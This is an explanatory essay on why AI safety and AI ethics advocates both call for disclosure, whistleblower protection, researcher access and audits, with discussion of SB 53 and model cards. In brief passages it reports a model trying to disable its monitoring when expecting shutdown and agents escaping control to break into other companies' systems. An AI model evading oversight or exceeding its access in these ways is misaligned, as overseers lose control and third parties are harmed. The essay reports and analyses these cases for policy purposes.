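# Transparency, whistleblower protection and researcher access as common demands of AI safety and AI ethics advocates

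## Who are the AI safety and AI ethics camps, and what do they disagree about?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who want to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does. The safety camp worries mainly about severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of the systems they build. The ethics camp worries mainly about harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The two have competed for attention, money and lawmakers' time, and members of each have accused the other of working on the wrong problem.

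Even so, both camps have come to ask for the same four things. Disclosure rules would require AI companies to publish how they build and test their systems and what has gone wrong with them. Whistleblower protection would let employees report dangers without being fired or sued. Researcher access would let outsiders test a system for flaws without the company closing their accounts or suing them. Audits would have an independent assessor check a company's practices against a stated standard. All four demands are procedural. They cover who must disclose, test or report and whom the law protects, but leave open which risk matters most.

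### Where the camps come from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. Bostrom reasoned that the outcome could be so good or so bad that people must work out how to align such a system with human aims before it exists. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence developed from current methods will escape control and kill everyone. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by machine learning researchers, turned these worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from doing damage while pursuing its goal or gaming the score it learns from, and how to supervise work that people cannot fully check. The paper's lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic,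 one of the largest AI companies, and this closeness between the safety camp and the industry explains much of the suspicion that follows.

Much of the AI safety camp's moral case comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members treat preventing human extinction as a long-term priority.

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. Its researchers ask whose interests a system serves and who is harmed when it fails, and they tend to look beyond technical fixes to regulation and to involving affected people in design. According to Roytburg and Miller, when a system fails, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for an existing inequality that the system has absorbed and spread.

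The two camps also have separate institutions. Safety nonprofits include the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found (Fortune, 2023). Ethics organizations include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Timnit Gebru founded DAIR after losing her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. According to Time, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations in academic publishing stay within one field.

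Three invented cases show how the two camps' priorities differ. In case A, a hiring model rejects qualified applicants of one ethnic group. In B, a chatbot encourages a distressed adult to harm himself. In C, testers find that a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models, breaks into outside computer systems. The ethics camp would start with A and the safety camp with C. B is harder to place because it fits the concerns of both. A product on the market has hurt someone, which is the kind of harm the ethics camp focuses on. The chatbot has also done something its makers never intended, which is how safety researchers describe most of what they fear.

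### Spring 2023: a letter and a reply

The quarrel became public in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The letter's reasons were mostly the safety camp's. It described labs in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

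The first note to the letter, however, cited a founding text of the other camp, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of ever larger language models. Its title reflects the view that such a model strings words together by probability, without understanding them. None of the four welcomed the citation. Mitchell objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters (the Musk Foundation was a major donor), and added: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

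Their joint reply, which DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, was harsher. The four accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" in the service of longtermism, the view that the very long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They said the letter overlooked the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to talk of "digital minds" because it could lead people to blame a chatbot for harm when the company that built it is responsible.

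The four overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, but as dangers of a coming generation of machines. The pause was also aimed at future systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the institute sought no ban on systems already on the market, so the pause would not have helped the applicants in case A.

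Set side by side, the two texts have more in common than their tone suggests.

| Matter | Future of Life Institute | DAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking systems | The same, which the four had already proposed in 2021 |
| Outside checks | Safety protocols "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts"; an "auditing and certification ecosystem" | No mention of audits |
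| Disclosure | A "public and verifiable" pause; nothing on training data | A duty to "document and disclose the training data and model architectures" |
| Responsibility | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Agreed, and not academics who depend on Silicon Valley money either; the people most affected should have a say |
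| Whistleblowers | No mention | No mention |

The two camps asked for nearly the same thing on watermarking, liability and the power of executives. Their other requests complement each other, since an auditor needs to know what data went into a model, and a published description of the data is more useful if someone independent has checked it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a rule that people support for different reasons an incompletely theorized agreement.

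These demands overlap only in part. The pause letter's signatories wanted audits so that labs could show a more powerful system was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" before going ahead, and they wanted the labs to help write the protocols. Bender and her three colleagues wanted disclosure so that companies would answer for what they had already sold. They also rejected the idea that ever larger models were inevitable and that people could choose only how fast they arrived.

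### The distraction argument

The March 2023 reply rests on a claim that the ethics camp has made many times since, now known as the distraction argument. The argument is that talent, funding and attention are finite, so the more the public and lawmakers devote to a speculative catastrophe, the less remains for harm that is happening now, mostly to people with little power. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute applied this to law in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

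The argument gained force in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics suspected that companies were publicizing the dangers of their own product because doing so helped them. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, writing that companies point regulators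 to imaginary scenarios while wrongful arrests, wage theft by algorithmic management, and discrimination in housing and health care continue.

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped draft the extinction statement, answered in August with *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most of the signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work in industry. They mainly argued that present and future harms have the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. They gave the example of a health care algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in for need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. The other cause is competition without much accountability, which pushes companies and agencies to deploy systems before checking them. Brauner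 and Chan concluded that independent audits would serve both camps, since audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could one day catch a system that subverts human control.

This is a good argument for shared remedies, but it doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget. A regulator who spends the year testing for rogue behaviour can't spend that time on hiring software, even if both problems have the same root. Others in the safety camp therefore appeal to how much harm a mistake could do. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, suggests that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention.

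In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk reduces concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how bad it would be. The existential-threat headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Concern about these harms stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. In the second experiment, however, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge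 of statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi found no such fall in the third and largest experiment.

The experiments show that reading a few headlines does not lessen people's worries about AI's present harms. Some in the safety camp thought this settled the matter, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes further than the experiments, because Myers West's complaint was about regulators and enforcement, and an online survey of the public cannot show what regulators attend to or enforce.

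Engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to translate into anything they can build or measure. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

### The same argument in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that such warnings, sincere or not, give the industry an excuse to neglect the harm AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026) on 1 October, Gebru spoke of "a ploy for regulatory capture",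 meaning that companies want to shape the rules to their own advantage, and said that existing laws should hold them liable. The charge has become popular well outside the ethics camp. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Donald Trump, made it against Anthropic in nearly the same words.

Since 2023, however, at least one of the safety camp's concerns has stopped being speculative. Over the summer, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents, so Case C was no longer hypothetical. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* cites these incidents as grounds for taking loss of control seriously and regulating AI strictly. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, and someone who doubted the extinction risk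 in 2023 can still doubt it.

The distraction argument survives in a narrower form. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, also in The Nation, focuses on the danger of AI that obeys. Its example is Lavender, a tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Lavender did not go out of control, so a safety test for rogue behaviour would not have detected a problem.

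### People in neither camp

The two labels leave out a lot of people. The climate writer Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, all signed the extinction statement, though none of them is an obvious member of the safety camp.

Other academics who evaluate AI systems doubt both framings. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, with large effects, rather than as a separate species. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as rejecting "both utopian and dystopian visions". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Narayanan wrote with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argues that the executives who signed the extinction statement should shut down their data centres and hand everything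 to governments if they believe that present systems or their immediate successors might kill us all.

Kapoor and Narayanan also opposed the pause. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed with the signatories that misinformation, labour and safety are the main risks, but argued that the letter misrepresented each one. They worried less about machine-made propaganda than about careless use, such as at the news site CNET, which had found errors in 41 of 77 articles that it drafted with an automated tool. On labour, they pointed to the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. They shared the ethics camp's complaint that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen", but their remedy was ordinary product safety and consumer protection law, fitted to each use. They also put near-term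 security flaws, such as assistants that attackers can trick into leaking personal data, among the most pressing risks.

They also expected the letter to make it harder for outside researchers to study the flaws AI models already had, because more talk of dangerous capabilities would give companies more reason to lock their models down. OpenAI had already given the danger of misuse as one reason for publishing so little about GPT-4.

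## How can people who disagree about the risks agree on procedure?

Judges often agree on a decision without agreeing on why it is right. Suppose a hospital fires a nurse for reporting unsafe equipment, and two judges both think she should get her job back. One is thinking of the patients whom future reports will protect, while the other believes that people have a right to tell the truth about their work. Both can sign a ruling that employers may not punish safety reports, and the ruling doesn't have to mention either reason.

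Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that in much of law, people settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and go no further than the case requires. When they disagree about a principle, they move down to something more particular. Sunstein thought this made societies more stable and let people who differ deeply show each other respect. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic discussion and quote an old observation that people who differ about the ultimate standard of conduct often agree on secondary ends.

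*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. People can share an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires, or they can share a particular practice while disagreeing about the theory behind it. A coalition can agree on the abstract formula that AI companies should be transparent and still be far from agreeing on a practice, such as requiring a company to report a death within fifteen days.

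### From the courts to AI policy

Several researchers had tried to reconcile the two camps before anyone applied Sunstein's work to the dispute. They mostly spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, which correspond roughly to the ethics and safety camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the factions reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies because these could shape what comes later, and that people focused on the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

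In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) thought these labels too crude. "Long-term" can refer to problems that only much more advanced AI would cause, or to problems with lasting consequences that may begin soon, such as a race between countries. They suggested asking separately how capable a system is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. Case C, the frontier model that breaks into outside systems, shows why this helps. The model exists now and the damage so far may be slight, but someone who fears loss of control sees the start of something extreme.

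All of these proposals require each camp to see more merit in the other's concerns. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed instead that the camps keep their disagreements and cooperate on selected policies through incompletely theorized agreements.

They suggest, from historical examples, that experts who quarrel in public lose influence over policy. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in print about nanotechnology, and the dispute left the public with a caricature of the field. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for recombinant DNA research. So did the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three chosen examples can't prove the rule, and the missile case fits the proposal badly because those scientists had worked out a shared theory of nuclear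 deterrence as well as a shared policy.

Stix and Maas also argue that time is short. AI policy was still young and flexible, but it would harden as companies and politicians settled into their positions. Lawmakers who saw two feuding groups might also treat both as ordinary interest groups. The underlying dispute would not end soon, since the camps differ over how much uncertainty to accept before acting and over whether the failures of present systems are small versions of the failures to fear later. Stix and Maas conclude that people should act on what they agree on when a practical matter is urgent and the theoretical dispute is stuck. They admit that others may contest whether either condition holds.

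They compare their proposal to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, a better-known idea in political philosophy. Rawls wanted to know how people with incompatible religions and moral outlooks could live under one political system, and answered that each could endorse the same principles of justice for their own reasons. An incompletely theorized agreement also unites people with different starting points, but they agree on less. Rawls's citizens share the basic principles of their political life, and he expected that commitment to hold when the balance of power shifted. Sunstein's judges share a ruling and perhaps a sentence of explanation. For an overlapping consensus, the two AI camps would have to agree on some principle of what AI companies owe the public, while an incompletely theorized agreement only requires them to back the same clause in a bill.

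### Why procedure is easier to share

Stix and Maas mostly suggested areas of policy for cooperation, namely the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI to watch and steer people. The camps would still have to decide what to restrict in each area, but they can agree on procedural demands without settling that first.

People with very different forecasts about AI can still support the same procedures. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The three *AI 2027* writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for an AI that can do virtually everything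 the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Yet all five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbors for independent researchers.

The essay's signatories still disagreed about the future of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The essay shows that people can disagree about the speed of AI and still want the same procedures. It is weaker evidence about the ethics camp, because nobody from DAIR or the AI Now Institute wrote it. Its signatories also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which much of the ethics camp would dispute. The moral disagreement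 between the camps is a separate obstacle.

People who disagree about the risks can agree on disclosure partly because each side expects the information to support its case. A safety researcher thinks that test results will reveal models that deceive their testers or escape their controls. A critic of hiring software thinks that published error rates will reveal discrimination. Both can be right, and even where their predictions conflict, each has a reason to want the evidence published. The Asterisk essay describes its writers' joint work on measurements that could show which of their two predicted futures was arriving.

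This works less well when the camps read the same document differently. If a developer announces that its model broke into another company's systems, safety researchers will see a warning, while some in the ethics camp, following the reasoning of the distraction argument, will see an advertisement for a powerful product.

Both camps also distrust the companies, though for partly different reasons. The ethics camp mainly doubts their motives, because a firm that profits from a discriminatory product has little reason to look for the discrimination. Safety researchers worry about competition too, but they also doubt that a company understands its own system. The Asterisk writers all expect AI to keep misbehaving in ways that evaluations often miss. Even a perfectly honest developer would therefore need outside testers, as would a highly competent one whose honesty was in doubt.

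Both camps can support a duty to report without agreeing on whose risk matters more. Anyone who signed the 2023 pause letter accepted, at least for six months, that more powerful future systems deserved the first intervention. A duty to report doesn't require that ranking, so groups that work on AI's present effects, such as AlgorithmWatch, can support one without changing their priorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level abilities, as the sole focus.

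Finally, a reporting duty doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. Stix and Maas favoured rules that would work whether or not AI advanced further. A duty to report serious accidents will still apply to whatever is on the market in three years, when a law against one dangerous technique may be useless.

### What happens when someone drafts the rule

The demand described so far is general, but a law needs details. At least four of them determine whose problems the law covers: the threshold for which companies must comply, the event that obliges them to act, who receives the report, and what happens to a company that doesn't send one.

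In case A, the hiring software comes from a small firm. Each applicant sees only a rejection, so the pattern shows up only across thousands of applications. In case B, the chatbot belongs to one of the largest AI companies, and the man is badly hurt. The harm is plain, and the company has a record of the conversation. In case C, the model belongs to another large company, which has not released it. Nobody is injured, and at first only the developer knows about the break-ins.

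A hypothetical law would require companies that train the most capable models to tell a state emergency agency about any test or accident that suggests a risk of mass casualties, or pay a fine. We assume the break-ins in case C count, because the same skills could shut down hospitals or a power grid. The table shows what happens to each case when the drafters change the threshold or the trigger.

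| Version of the rule | A: hiring model | B: chatbot | C: break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Threshold lowered to cover every company that sells or trains AI | Excluded: no mass casualties | Excluded: one person hurt | Included |
| Trigger changed to any death or serious injury | Excluded: no injury, and the firm is too small | Included | Excluded until someone is hurt |
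| Trigger changed to any serious unintended behaviour | Excluded: the firm is too small | Included | Included |
| Threshold lowered to every company, and trigger changed to unequal treatment of ethnic groups | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

Case A is the hardest to bring in because the original draft excludes it twice, by company size and by kind of harm. A lawmaker could extend the law to every AI firm in the country and tell the ethics camp that its concerns had been met, without helping the rejected applicants. But if the law already covered unequal treatment by any company, exempting small firms would exclude case A again. Thresholds and triggers in real laws can be just as selective. California's SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

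The choice of recipient can exclude people whom the text appears to include. If the hiring firm sends its error rates to an agency that keeps them secret, the applicants never learn that they have a claim, so publication would help them. In case C, publishing the details too early could help the next intruder, so the developer should first tell the firm whose computers the model entered and an agency that understands computer security, which probably employs nobody who investigates discrimination.

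Penalties also suit some cases better than others. A $1 million fine could put the hiring firm out of business but would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue. A right to sue is useful to the applicants in A and the injured man in B. In C, the firm that suffered the break-in could sue, but the people the safety camp most wants to protect haven't been harmed yet, so a regulator's power to stop the release matters more for them.

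Sunstein's account has a problem when applied to AI. His judges escape a dispute by moving to something more particular, whereas the AI camps agree that companies should report their failures but disagree over the particulars, because choosing a threshold or trigger for reporting brings back the question of which harm matters more. Stix and Maas warned of a similar danger. They argued that a sloppy agreement could settle on vague principles and give the appearance of consensus without affecting policy, and that this would be worse than open disagreement.

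Legislators can avoid some of the conflict by writing several triggers into one law, or by passing separate laws for hiring tools, chatbots and frontier models, since covering one risk doesn't require dropping another. Each addition, though, brings in another industry that will lobby against the bill, and a regulator with a fixed budget has to decide which reports to read first. The camps can postpone ranking the risks for a long time, but someone will eventually do it, perhaps an official neither camp chose.

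### Is seeing enough?

Even a well-drafted disclosure law may not make anyone accountable. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten ways in which letting people see how a system works can fail to help them understand it or hold someone responsible for it. The most basic is that disclosure may not reach anyone with the power to act. When a wrong continues after the public learns of it, people can become cynical. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have carried on despite years of calls for transparency.

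Some of their other points apply directly to AI. Companies can bury an important fact in a mass of documents. A disclosure describes a system at one moment, and the developer may have changed the chatbot in case B by the time an investigator reads about it. Access to a system's inner workings may not be enough to explain them. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had full access to the system but, according to Ananny and Crawford, could not say exactly where the fault lay. Disclosure also relies on individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do, which is hard for someone like a rejected job applicant.

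Neither camp asks for disclosure alone, which is the best reply to Ananny and Crawford's criticism that transparency is insufficient. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its report, auditors can interpret documents that ordinary users can't, and outside researchers can test the system as it behaves today. Such testing fits Ananny and Crawford's own view that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them. They don't reject transparency, but they want to know who can act on what it reveals.

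Exposure has also led to change when campaigners, courts or lawmakers acted on it. Stix and Maas credit high-profile incidents with driving changes such as the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications, and a law on AI in video job interviews. We can't tell from such cases how often nobody acts on a disclosure.

The other three demands still don't give outsiders power over a company's decisions. An auditor may find that the hiring model discriminates, but the company can keep selling it. Unless the law attaches a penalty, a ban or a right to compensation to such a finding, the decision stays with the company.

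### Does procedure crowd out real limits?

Some critics go further and suspect that procedure will replace the limits they want. Publishing a safety report costs a company less than withdrawing a product, and a lawmaker who passes a reporting law can claim to have dealt with AI. Stix and Maas have a related worry about their own proposal, that two communities that settle early for one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer another. In the test cases, the better policy might be a ban on scoring applicants with models that nobody has checked for bias, a duty to end dangerous chatbot conversations, or a rule against releasing a model that breaks into computers.

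But limits are hard to enforce without evidence. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, but the applicants in case A can't see it. A reporting duty would make the existing ban easier to enforce. The quarrel over the pause letter also showed that there is no agreed set of limits for procedure to displace. Some agreement on substance is possible, though. The Asterisk writers also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

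The seriousness of the objection depends on what else the law does. A duty to publish adds to existing protections if victims can still sue and regulators can still impose bans. But if the same law treats a filed report as a defence in court, filing one protects the company from liability, and the injured man in case B is worse off than he would be without the law.

### What if the reasons pull apart?

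People who support a rule for different reasons may abandon it at different times. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially "brittle", because nobody has worked out what would make the parties stop agreeing. They describe the arrangement as a stopgap and think deeper debate has to continue.

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that covers all three test cases, and the industry offers to stop opposing it if the sponsors drop the section on hiring software. A safety advocate who supported the bill to prevent catastrophe would still get what she wanted, and her reasons wouldn't oblige her to refuse. An ethics advocate would be in the same position if the deal protected job applicants but dropped the section on frontier models. A shared principle of the kind Rawls had in mind, such as people's right to know how a system has affected them, would give each of them a reason to hold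 out for the other's section. Loyalty or the expectation of needing each other's votes next year might do the same, but agreeing on procedure doesn't create either.

Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a landmark that this kind of agreement made possible. Governments with very different philosophies accepted it in 1948, and it has lasted. But most of its articles are closer to Sunstein's abstract formulas than to his particular practices, and governments have been able to interpret them in their own ways. A reporting law with a fixed threshold and a fine leaves much less room for interpretation.

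## What do AI companies have to disclose, and whose risks does it cover?

AI companies published descriptions of their systems years before any law required it. AI safety and AI ethics advocates each developed their own kinds of document, and today's laws borrow from both.

### Model cards and safety frameworks

The ethics camp proposed disclosure documents before the safety camp did. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a dataset attach a sheet explaining why and how they collected it, what it contains and which uses they advise against. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of operating limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed a similar document for trained models, which gives a model's intended uses and its test results, with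 separate figures for groups that differ in age, sex or skin type.

The separate figures matter because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the hiring model in case A assesses 1,000 qualified applicants, 900 from the majority and 100 from an ethnic minority. If it passes 855 of the majority applicants and 45 of the minority applicants, its overall success rate is 90 percent, but the rates for the two groups are 95 percent and 45 percent. A model card for this system would show both group rates.

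The safety camp's documents deal with what a model might be able to do, either when someone misuses it or when it acts on its own. In a safety framework, a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will add. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. When a company releases a model, it usually reports its test results in a system card. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's card for o1, which reports that the model tried to disable its monitoring in 5 percent of trials when testers led it to expect that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

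A disclosure document's name no longer shows whether it covers the risks that concern AI ethics advocates or those that concern AI safety advocates. Google calls its 2025 document on Gemini 2.5 Pro a "model card", but Bommasani, Singer and colleagues quote a passage from it about the model's ability to help with serious cyberattacks. That ability had passed Google's early warning threshold.

All of these documents describe a system before or at its release. Safety advocates also want companies to report incidents that happen afterward, as airlines and drug makers already do.

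### How much do companies disclose by choice?

In October 2023 researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of foundation models, general models on which others can build products. A developer gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, ranging from how it builds the model to how people use it. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues cite the wages a developer pays its data workers as an example. Those wages are a concern of the ethics camp, but the index also covers information about how developers reduce risks.

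The ten developers in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged 37 points, with scores ranging from 12 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024, the index covered 14 developers and the average rose to 58, but they still disclosed little about where their data came from (32 percent of the available points), how they mitigated risks (31 percent) and what effects their models had once in use (15 percent). In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average fell back to 40. IBM came first among that year's 13 companies, which Stanford University (2025) divides into three clusters with averages of around 75, 35 and 15.

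Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in the 2025 edition, which was the first to revise the original indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies doesn't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, though the revised indicators might explain some of it. The differences between companies are easier to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, since nothing pushes the whole industry towards more or less disclosure.

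### The California Report's argument for a duty

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three scholars to advise the state on what to do instead. Their teams published the California Report in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who works on the transparency index, was one of its two lead writers. The other contributors included both AI ethics and AI safety advocates. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a co-author of the model cards paper, helped write it, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, reviewed a draft.

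The report starts from what an international panel led by Bengio called the "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act on thin evidence, their rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers can respond with rules that produce evidence, such as rules on disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harm.

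Bommasani and colleagues support this with the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and oil companies, which knew more about climate change than they shared with policymakers. They don't claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they argue that when only the seller does the research, nobody else can tell whether its public statements match what it knows. They therefore recommend "trust but verify", in which a company describes its own system and outsiders can check the description.

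The report also argues that policy should often favour publishing the information, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Some matters may be better disclosed to an agency or an accredited auditor instead.

In their report, Bommasani and colleagues draw on Bengio's panel to sort AI risks by the strength of the evidence. They find clear evidence of harm from bias, scams, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent, and growing but still unclear evidence for hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law that followed the report requires companies to assess only the risks in the second group.

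### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and called its approach "very light-touch". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

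A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects its unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for these measures, but the state can fine a company for not following the framework it wrote. This encourages companies to be honest about what they do, but a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

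In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. A "system card or model card" with this information is enough. The law therefore recognizes the ethics camp's model card but doesn't require its most important part, error rates by ethnic group, age or sex.

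The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that drove 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations would not obviously meet this definition, since each conversation would probably count as a separate incident.

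Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, if someone dies or is hurt as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

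The developer has 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Normally every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

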